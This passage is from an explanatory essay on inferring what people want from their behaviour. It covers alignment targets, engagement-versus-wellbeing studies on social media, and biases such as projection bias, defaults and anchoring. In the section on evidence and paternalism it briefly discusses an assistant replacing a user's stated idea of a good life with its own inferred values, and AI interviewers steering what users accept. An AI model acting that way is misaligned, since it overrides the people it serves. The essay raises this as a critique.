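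SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He still has to weigh pleasure against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no principle of rational choice for doing so. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking the item at the front, as Joe does. If a theorist insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, which would not be one Joe already had.

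This argument applies to choices such as cake or fruit, which have no ranking independent of people's judgement, but not to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people are mistaken when they buy the same energy from a more expensive supplier, because prices rank the suppliers regardless of anyone's judgement. The coin bets that Kőszegi and Rabin analysed can be ranked in a similar way.

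Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for it, and regrets her sugar binges as soon as they are over. It seems safe to say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, whatever goes on inside her head. *The Econ within or the Econ above* generalises this by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. On the procedural idea, a preference is rational if the right kind of reasoning produced it, which seems to require something like an inner reasoner. On the structural idea, a person is rational if their beliefs, desires and intentions fit together. Purified preferences are then the ones a person would have if all of these fitted together. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the economics they were criticising,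 but maintained their objection.

The structural account removes the mysterious agent, but it gives a clear answer only when most of a person's attitudes agree, as they do in Hausman's example. The woman with the crisps could make her attitudes coherent by giving up either the crisps or the regret, and coherence alone does not favour one over the other.

### Which attitude should count

Suppose, however, that each of the woman's attitudes is perfectly stable. An observer would still have to decide which of them to infer.

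The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted to revive experienced utility, added up moment by moment. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its end instead of its total pain, so an observer who relied on their choices would infer that they like extra pain.

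If choices don't reliably track experience, an observer could ask people how happy they are. But Infante and colleagues point out that these reports also depend on context. People judging their whole lives give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. Adding up their feelings moment by moment avoids some of this bias, but it assumes that only how life feels matters.

Experiments on rats show that wanting and liking can change independently. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger, would starve with food beside them. Yet when sugar was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, a sign that they still liked it. Raising dopamine makes animals work harder for sweet food, but they show no more pleasure in eating it. Behaviour such as reaching into a bag of crisps is therefore better evidence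 of wanting than of liking.

In a study published in 2012, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones gave about 2,700 people hypothetical dilemmas, such as a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. For each dilemma, people reported which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers matched 83% of the time. The mismatches followed a pattern; for example, people favoured the better-paid job more strongly when choosing than when predicting happiness. Their expectations about family happiness, social status, control over their lives and sense of purpose helped to explain the choices that predicted happiness did not.

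So in ordinary dilemmas, people's choices are a fairly good guide to what they expect will make them happy, and the exceptions need not be mistakes. Someone who takes a harder job to support their parents may know that they will be less happy. However, the study compares people's predictions of what they would choose with their predictions of what would make them happy, and they can be wrong about both.

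### Desires about desires

Philosophers have tried to say which of a person's attitudes count as the person's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when the addict takes the drug, the desire behind the act is in a sense not the addict's own. On this account, an observer should ask whether the woman wants to act on her craving for crisps. If she does, she is like Frankfurt's willing addict, who is content to act on the desire for the drug.

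Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If the woman also wished she could stop fretting about snacks, Frankfurt would need a reason to stop at her second desire rather than go on to her third. Watson proposed separating what moves people from what they value, meaning the aims they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. He imagined a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but sees no value in doing so, however strong the urge.

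Watson's distinction explains why behaviour can be such poor evidence of values. Behaviour reflects whatever motivated someone, so it reveals their values only when those values motivated it. The distinction also seems to favour the woman's afternoon judgement. But Watson later conceded that people can fully embrace something they do not judge best. She might stand by an evening of crisps and a bad film without thinking it the best use of her time, and it would be odd to say that she did not value it.

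If people learn partly by reinforcement, their brains contain a reward signal that strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it. A machine might aim for this signal instead. It differs from the reward function in IRL, which need not correspond to anything in the brain. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin assessed whether AI systems should promote what this signal rewards. He found some reason to think that doing so would help people lead good lives, but considerable uncertainty, because psychologists have not settled how human reward works or even what the term should cover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite him when they question whether the idea of a human reward function is coherent.

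In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, listed six possible targets for AI alignment. A machine that does the woman's shopping would behave differently depending on which target it was given.

| What the machine follows | What it might do about the crisps |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Buy exactly what is on her list |
| Her expressed intentions | Buy a small bag if that is what she meant by "some crisps" |
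| Her revealed preferences | Keep crisps in stock, since she eats them on 73% of evenings |
| Her informed preferences | Skip the packet with the false fat label, which she would reject if she knew |
| Her interests or well-being | Buy crisps only if they do her more good than harm, whatever she thinks |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as she or society defines that, which could include considering a flatmate who is trying to give up crisps |

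Gabriel favoured the last row. Standard IRL aims at the third, and a better model of the woman's mistakes would move it towards the fourth. However much data its designers had about her, they could not use it to decide which row to choose.

### Reasons instead of rankings

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most of these difficulties come from treating preferences as basic. In their view, people derive preferences from reasons and values, so a bare ranking leaves out what an observer most needs to know. If the woman skips the crisps one evening because she has promised her daughter to eat better, she will probably skip the chocolate too, but if she skips them because this flavour is dull, she will probably still eat the chocolate. An observer who knows only that she skipped the crisps can't tell which to expect.

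Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps. The person evaluates each option by several standards, such as taste, health and keeping promises, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and finally acts. Using an ordinary reward function means assuming that the weighing always succeeds and that the weights stay fixed. In their model, the weights can depend on context and the weighing can fail. Their example of a failure is someone deciding whether to remain in severe poverty in a democracy or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

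The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another. Suppose that someone can't rank a career in law against one in philosophy. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year would make law the better choice, but such a small raise usually doesn't settle the matter. Chang says that the careers are "on a par", and that people can decide by committing themselves to one of them. Their choice would then reflect that commitment, and an observer would be wrong to infer that they had already ranked one career above the other.

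Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept a single reward function for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one thing off against another, such as planning travel or buying groceries. The smart pantry makes groceries a less convincing example.

For general-purpose assistants, they propose aiming instead for the standards that make someone a good assistant. An assistant that met those standards would not assume it knew what the woman wanted, or that what she wanted in one setting carried over to another. It would help her think through a hard choice without pretending one answer was best, and it would put her deeper values ahead of a passing request. Developers may already be doing something like this, because raters mostly judge whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally like to receive it.

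In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that machines and institutions should represent values in more detail. They object to preference rankings because a ranking records choices driven by addiction, social pressure and sincere conviction in the same way. They also object to plain written principles because these are too vague. Telling a chatbot to be helpful, for example, doesn't settle whether answering a student's take-home exam counts as help. They propose "thick models of value", which record how one value supports another and restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what anyone says.

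One working example is moral graph elicitation, in which people talk to a language model about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. They describe what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, for example whether a reply is kind or supportive. People who would vote for opposite outcomes can agree on much of this. A preference survey would instead record which outcome they favour, and a request for principles might collect slogans from both sides.

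### Evidence and paternalism

These proposals change what an assistant should do with knowledge about a person, but the assistant still needs that knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that an assistant would have to learn each user's preferences, and treat that as a separate task from learning how to assist. In the woman's case, learning her preferences is most of the task. An assistant that puts her values above her passing requests should discourage the crisps if she values moderation, and fetch them if she values taking an evening off from it. Her behaviour is consistent with both, so the identification problem that arose for rewards also arises for values.

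Interviews could help, but people may construct their answers just as they construct prices in a gambling experiment. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what users wanted from what they merely accepted at the system's suggestion. That warning also applies to interviews about values, especially when a language model conducts them. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations so far.

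Critics can also object that somebody has to decide which of a person's motives count as values. Edelman and colleagues answer that they restrict only the form of values and leave their content to individuals and communities. But it is hard to restrict the form without also restricting the content. One approach they describe excludes aims that merely serve some further end, such as acquiring wealth. They also imagine an assistant that works out that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" and not living as long as possible. Many users would welcome that insight, but if a user did want to live as long as possible, the assistant would be replacing that person's idea of a good life with its own.

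Economists have traditionally deferred to people's choices, which Thoma (2020) describes as a form of humility about other people's interests. She notes that inconsistent choices make this humility much harder, because there may be no single preference to defer to. Sunstein and Thaler go further and argue that a cafeteria manager can't avoid influencing people, since something has to go at the front of the counter.

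That argument shows that the manager must choose a display, but not that the choice must be for the customers' own good. Infante and colleagues would rather see policies that make it easier for people to choose than policies that satisfy a reconstructed preference. A shopping assistant designed this way might offer the woman both sizes of bag and let her set her own limit in advance. It would still have to decide what to do at nine o'clock, when she asks it to lift the limit.

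## How far automatic and impulsive choices depart from what people say they want

If people's choices in the moment rarely departed from what they say they want, requests like the one at nine o'clock would matter little. The four views would lead to nearly the same advice about most people, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave few options unranked. The best data on the size of this gap come from online platforms, which record enormous numbers of small choices about posts and videos, many made with little thought. Researchers can also ask users what they think of the same items.

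### Wanted and unwanted items in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled someone scrolling through a stream of posts or videos as having two systems. The impulsive system reacts only to the current item. The item appeals to it with probability p, and the person then goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective system would still gain from another with probability q; otherwise it gains nothing more in that session. An item it still gains from is worth v on average, and every item takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

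The wanted part of a session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W more than the alternative. After that, the person leaves at the first item that fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. So for the whole session

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

If q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1, the person wants five items in an average session, whatever the value of p.

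| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The session in the last row would never take place, because the reflective system also decides whether to open the app. It foresees the unwanted items, so the person stays away once p rises above 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are longest at exactly the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. A platform that tuned its content by session length would see sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quit, even if it cared only about making its users happy and took longer sessions as a sign of success.

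Session lengths alone do not show whether users are better off. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises to 0.875, sessions also grow to nine items, but the net benefit is 7 instead of 1. Even a complete record of session lengths may not help, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of every length unchanged. Sessions average six items whether q is 0.8 and p is 0.5 or the reverse, but the person wants five of those items in the first case and only two in the second. The person will still visit in the second case if those two items are valuable enough.

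Appealing to impulse can also benefit people. Suppose that more gripping items are also more enjoyable, with v = 2 + p. The net benefit then peaks at 6.5, when p is about 0.55, compared with 5 when nothing appeals to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a party host who keeps refilling the bowls. It is fine for the host to refill the salad, but guests who empty the bowl of crisps may want someone to move it out of reach.

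In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual ones, and they openly call this assumption normative. They explain how a gap between engagement and benefit could arise, but measuring it takes experiments.

### Turning off autoplay

With autoplay, the next episode starts unless the viewer does something. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) had some viewers turn it off and compared their viewing with the previous six months and with a control group. The 76 participants were already moderate to heavy users, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. Without autoplay, they watched 21 minutes less a day, their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, and they took about 24 seconds longer between programmes. The time between sessions did not change,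 so they weren't making up for the lost viewing by coming back sooner.

We would expect this pattern if autoplay adds unwanted episodes to the end of a session. But having to reach for the remote may also have put people off some episodes they would have been glad to watch. The experiment measures how much viewing depends on the default, and autoplay causes at most that much unwanted viewing.

### What people do to restrain themselves

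Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a larger experiment that required less interpretation because participants decided for themselves what to cut. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

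A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for any app, starting the next day. They were not paid to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the last three weeks of the twelve-week period. After three weeks with the limits, 58% gave up some money to keep them for another three weeks, and the average participant gave up $4.20.

The experiment provides several measures of unwanted use, and they differ a good deal:

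| Measure | Size |
|---|---|
| What people said they would ideally cut | About a fifth of all phone use |
| What their limits would have cut from their earlier use | 53 minutes a day, across all apps |
| What the limits did cut | 22 minutes a day, on the six apps |
| The same cut, minus time that moved to other apps | About 10 minutes a day |
| Long-run effect of self-control problems, from a model | 48 minutes a day, on the six apps |

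The first figure is an average over everyone, including the 42% who said they used their phones the right amount. The limits cut use by less than planned mainly because most people could "snooze" a limit, usually after a short wait, and often did. The gap implied by the same people's choices was therefore 53 minutes when they planned ahead, but much smaller once they could change their minds.

The last figure depends on habit, which Allcott and colleagues measured by paying another random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Because using the apps less had made people want them less, use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

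To get from the limits to the long-run figure, Allcott and colleagues assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and took the cut of 24 minutes in the first three weeks as its direct effect. They estimated from the payments that, in the long run, each minute of daily use adds about 0.49 minutes through habit. The full effect of temptation is therefore

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

or 31% of the use of these apps. This is the source of the often-quoted claim that self-control problems cause almost a third of social media use.

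Allcott and colleagues point out that if weaker habits double the effect of removing temptation, the limits should have cut more time as the weeks went by. Instead, the effect of the limits shrank slightly. People may have lost some motivation, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 48-minute estimate, unlike the experimental result of 22 minutes, depends on a theory of habit that the shrinking effect did not support.

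The effect of temptation also varies widely around the average. In the same model, it adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a platform that discounted everyone's screen time by 31% would misjudge most of its users.

People can spend much more time on something than they want to and lose little welfare as a result. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a charge of $1.09 an hour would reduce people's use to what they would choose in advance. The first unwanted minutes are nearly worth having and the last fall short by $1.09 an hour, so the average loss is half of that. For 24 unwanted minutes a day, the loss is about 22 cents, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep the limits. People reported less mindless use and less lost sleep with both treatments, but neither had a detectable effect on happiness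 or life satisfaction. The dollar estimates leave out effects that build up over years, such as those on friendships that people neglect or keep up online.

### Which choices depart most

Acting automatically may also change which items people choose. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied the tendency to favour one's own group, which psychologists have found to be stronger in snap decisions. They represent this tendency by adding a bias to the softmax formula. Under the formula, a user clicks on a post worth 1 to them 73% of the time if someone from their own group wrote it. If a quick reaction takes a fifth off the value of posts by people outside the group, the user clicks on those only 69% of the time, even if they would value them just as much on reflection.

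In the first experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly attached names to the recommendations to suggest each stranger's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Both groups chose about 18% of the films recommended by people unlike them. When the name suggested someone like them, the rate was 3.1 percentage points higher in the hurried group and 1.4 points higher in the unhurried group. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, the preference was 0.5 points under time pressure and 0.8 points without it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

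Agan and colleagues then trained recommendation programs on each set of choices. In both experiments, the program trained on hurried choices favoured the user's own group more than the other program did. The first experiment's programs favoured that group by 2.7 and 1 places in the ranking, and the second's by 3.3 and 1.9. They explain that a program averages over many similar choices, so it can pick up a bias too small to detect in the choices. That explains why the second experiment's rankings were biased at all, but it is a weaker explanation of why the hurried choices, which were if anything slightly less biased, produced the more biased ranking.

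Agan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern on a real platform, Facebook. Interviewers watched 662 American users share their screens and noted the race of the person behind each of the first 60 posts in their News Feeds. The users rated how much they wanted to see each personal post, from 1 to 7. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places. These shifts are modest in a list of 60, though they could add up over years of scrolling.

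The audit also measures the gap directly for 104 of the American users. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that the user rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook displayed, and 59.9% of the last ten that the user had reacted to or commented on. So users favoured their own race about 15 percentage points more in what they did than in what they said they wanted. Haste may not explain all of that difference, because a "like" is also a social gesture. People may like a close friend's photo out of friendship even if they would give it a low rating.

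Agan and colleagues attribute the bias to automatic behaviour mainly because they found none in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a separate survey, users said they thought harder about whom to befriend than about how to react to posts. Among 436 American users, suggested friends of the user's own race ranked no higher than others, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about a fifth of a place. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also take this contrast as evidence that automatic behaviour contributes to the bias. However, the lists of posts and suggested friends differ in many other ways, and the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was. The comparison is suggestive, and the film experiments that might have supported it gave mixed results.

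In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. They then asked the users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

In an audit of Twitter's algorithm, users slightly preferred the tweets it chose to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. In this audit, engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted from tweets in general, but a poor guide to what they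 wanted from political tweets.

Time spent on a site can also be hard to interpret when its ranking is designed to be better for society. During the 2024 US presidential election, researchers used a browser extension to re-rank posts in this way for thousands of people over six months. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X (formerly Twitter). Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that the researchers do not know why, but guesses that X had become so infuriating that the new ranking came as a relief. That would fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which lowering p can bring back users who had been staying away, but changes of less than half a minute a day are weak support for any theory.

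### Whether stated preferences are better evidence

These studies measure how far people's behaviour differs from what they say. The gap could be large because people act against their values, or because they describe themselves as they would like to be. For example, someone who tells a researcher that they want more serious news may be expressing an ideal they have little wish to live by.

Agan and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. A participant who wanted to hide a bias would also have had to keep track of their ratings across dozens of posts. Still, participants were rating their friends' posts with an interviewer watching, so some may have rated them generously.

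The Twitter audit suggests that people's stated preferences can still be partisan. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the resulting selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues contrast this with the Facebook findings and suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. A platform that ranked by stated preference instead of engagement would therefore remove only some of the bias. However, the sample of tweets was small and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

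*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to put together an ideal feed, participants chose more reliable posts and were more satisfied with the result. It is harder here to rule out that they were expressing ideals, because they were choosing for an invented person and considered what ought to be visible in a shared space as well as what that person would enjoy. Their choices may therefore be weak evidence of what they want to read themselves. The study also can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, because it excluded people who didn't show one.

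A better test is to give people the feed they asked for and see whether they like it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. When people instead specified their wishes through a structured manual method, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline. So acting on people's stated wishes helps only moderately, and the benefit depends on the method used to collect them. With either method, a sizeable minority preferred the baseline to the feed they had asked for.

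The screen-time limits are less open to this objection, because people who set them experienced the consequences. But the surveys guided participants to set limits that matched their stated ideals, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Before the experiment, only 5% of people used any app to restrict their phone use, although more than half said they used their phones too much.

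### When habit is a good guide

Practised habits often serve people well, so treating all automatic behaviour as error overestimates the gap between what people choose and what they say they want. Someone who opens the same weather app every morning without thinking is not failing to act on their values. If a researcher asked them to justify the choice, they might invent reasons for choosing a different app and then like it less.

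Habit can also build on earlier good decisions. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without habit formation people would use the six apps 75 minutes less a day, more than the 48 minutes they attribute to temptation. They do not count the 75 minutes as a mistake. Using an app today may lead people to use it more tomorrow because they have learned to use it well or made friends there.

The way people manage their habits looks more like a mistake. Participants who knew that the payments would start in three weeks accurately predicted that cutting down would have a lasting effect. They could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting down in advance, but they did so only about 12% as much as a fully forward-looking person would have. Allcott and colleagues interpret this gap between what participants predicted and how they acted as a form of projection bias.

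Habit may also mislead an observer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that people explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they would enjoy something new. A recommender that learns from those choices keeps offering familiar things. This gap would not show up as regret, because people seldom miss what they have never tried.

### What would settle the size of the gap

The main thing missing is a record of what the same people think of the same items before, during and after they use them. Based on the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform could collect part of this record by interrupting a small random sample of sessions at a random item and asking whether the user would still choose to be there. Users would say yes at about five items in nine in one of the two kinds of nine-item session described above, and at about eight in nine in the other. The platform could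 then distinguish sessions that now look the same because both are nine items long, provided that people answered honestly and the question came too rarely to change their habits.

Such answers would still come from one moment, so researchers would need to combine them with choices that have money at stake. They could repeat the limits experiment with a broader group, outside a pandemic and without coaching, and let participants buy or sell their limits at different times of day, including the moment when a limit cuts them off. If people who had lived with limits for several months would pay to keep them even at that moment, nearly everyone would agree that the use the limits prevented was unwanted. If they paid for limits every morning and paid to remove them every night, the experiment would have measured the conflict precisely, but researchers would still need a normative assumption to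 say how much of the use was a mistake.

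## How mood, framing and deception change choices

Someone who pays for a screen-time limit every morning and pays to remove it every night makes the two choices under different conditions. At night they may be tired or bored, and the app may present the choice differently. Most records of behaviour leave out these conditions, so an observer can easily mistake the effect of hunger or a preselected option for a lasting preference.

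### Choosing while hungry, cold or upset

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person picked a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The unhealthy options were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, and the healthy ones were apples and bananas. When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

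| When they ordered | When the snack came | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Just fed | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Just fed | 44% | about 83% |
| Just fed | Just fed | 26% | about 70% |

The people in the first two rows were all ordering for the same time of the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, but those who were hungry when they ordered chose far more junk food. Projection bias predicts this difference, while present bias alone does not. An observer who assumed softmax choice with a rationality parameter of 1 would estimate junk food's utility advantage at 1.3 for people who ordered while hungry and 0.2 for those who had just eaten.

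Projection bias can't explain the last row. These people had just eaten on both occasions, so their appetite when ordering was a good guide to their appetite a week later. Yet the share choosing junk food rose from 26% to about 70%. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias. If they are right, both biases affected choices in the same experiment, and an observer who corrected for only one would still get the wrong answer.

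Women ordered slightly less junk food than men in advance but took significantly more on the day. An observer who saw only the choices made on the day would conclude that women like junk food more than men do. The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day, so afternoon tiredness may explain some of the difference between the groups.

Weather has similar effects on purchases. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimated in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* that customers were 3.95% more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. This is a small effect, which would raise a 10% return rate to about 10.4%. But the returns are evidence that the weather had led some customers to buy things they didn't want for long. A shop that looked only at its orders would overestimate how much these customers valued the items.

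*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. People keep cars for years, so one sunny day should matter little. Projection bias would explain the result, but so, more simply, would sunshine drawing attention to a folding roof. Using data from an Italian online retailer, Bonan and colleagues (2024) found that people bought more air conditioners and fewer dryers on hotter days. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because someone who buys an air conditioner in a heatwave may want to use it that week.

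Mood can also affect what people learn about their options. In *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, Eldar and Niv (2015) had 56 people learn by trial and error which slot machines paid out 25 cents most often. The participants then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and learned about a new set of machines. Finally, they chose between old and new machines with similar odds. People who had reported unstable moods favoured the new machines if they had won on the wheel and the old ones if they had lost. People with stable moods showed no such bias.

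The wheel did not affect people's estimates of how often each machine paid out, so it seems to have changed how good the payouts felt. By the last game, its effect on their reported mood had largely faded, but the wheel still influenced their choices. An observer would infer that they preferred one machine to another, and recording their mood at the time of the choice would not reveal why.

The evidence for this effect was statistically borderline in both groups that Eldar and Niv tested. Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues (2024), in *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, used the same method with 45 volunteers and then with 74 others. Winning or losing on the wheel had no significant effect on how well people learned which shapes paid out. But when they chose between the shapes at least a day later, they tended to favour those they had learned about after a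 win over those learned about after a loss, even though their pay depended on picking the shapes with the best odds. The bias was again modest, and in the first group it was statistically clear on only one of the two test days.

Mood may also distort estimates of a person's character. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* reports tentative evidence, from one of two tasks, that people learned more from losses on stressful days and less from them on happy days. A researcher who tested someone only on a stressful day could mistake the effect of stress for a lasting sensitivity to loss.

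### Tired experts

Kleinberg and Mullainathan raise a similar problem about experts. Developers who want a program to read X-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they seldom have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. The program then learns to reproduce those diagnoses, including the ones radiologists made when tired, and the training data rarely include how long each radiologist had been working. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift.

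The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews an experiment in which 12 radiologists read bone X-rays, and their accuracy score fell from 0.93 to 0.81 after a night shift. In another study, trainees who worked for more than ten hours at a stretch had major discrepancies in 2% of their reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. But a trial covering more than a million women found no sign that readers missed more cancers as they worked through a batch of mammograms.

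More recent work also suggests that fatigue depends on how hospitals organise shifts and workloads. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 experts and found that their cancer detection rate stayed steady as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that emergency reports needed no more corrections at night than during the day. The hospital had lighter workloads at night, limited shifts to 12 hours and required long rests before and after night shifts.

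An observer could also mistake a change in skill for a change in values. In the million-woman trial, readers recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on but still found as many cancers, probably because they had become better at recognising harmless images. Someone who used doctors' decisions in doubtful cases to infer how much they feared missing an illness might instead conclude that the readers had begun to care less.

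### Defaults and anchors

How a choice is presented can have a much larger effect than these changes of state. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees, who previously had to sign up themselves, could still opt out. About 49% of those hired in the year before the change were saving through the plan, compared with 86% of those hired under the new system. Most of the new savers also kept both the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, a combination hardly anyone had chosen before.

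An observer who assumed softmax choice would infer that joining had no advantage for the earlier employees but an advantage of 1.8 for the later ones. Many of the later employees had probably not got round to changing the default rate of 3%, and others may have taken it as advice from their employer, but the observer might conclude that they wanted to save exactly that much.

Comparing the two systems reveals something about what people want. Suppose that the two groups of employees were alike, and that anyone who would join on their own would also stay in if enrolled automatically. Then 49% would save under either system, 14% would save under neither, and the other 37% would go along with the default. Among the 63% whose choice does not depend on the default, 78% prefer to save. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed this kind of reasoning in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*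 (2020). The choices of the other 37% do not show what they prefer, and it would be risky to assume that they are like the rest, because people with weak preferences may be the most likely to keep the default.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec demonstrated it in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003). They asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then had them make real bids. The fifth of students with the highest digits bid $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest digits bid $16.

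An observer relying on these bids would wrongly infer that some students valued the keyboard more than three times as much as others did. Yet more than 95% of the students bid more for the keyboard than for a trackball, so the bids were good evidence of which product they preferred, but not of how much either was worth to them.

### People who know they are being watched

Drivers on Google Maps gain nothing by taking a route they dislike, but in other settings people may change their behaviour because of what an observer will conclude. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants under social pressure, and discussed it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He was particularly interested in dictatorships that seemed secure until they suddenly collapsed, as in eastern Europe in 1989.

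Kuran illustrated this with ten people who all have some sympathy for the opposition. Each will say so publicly only if a large enough share of the group already does. Suppose that these shares, in per cent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person speaks out alone, so 10% of the group is in open opposition. Nobody else joins, because the next two people will join only once 20% have spoken out. Now suppose a bad experience lowers one of those two thresholds from 20% to 10%. That person joins and raises the share to 20%, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until 90% of the group is in open opposition.

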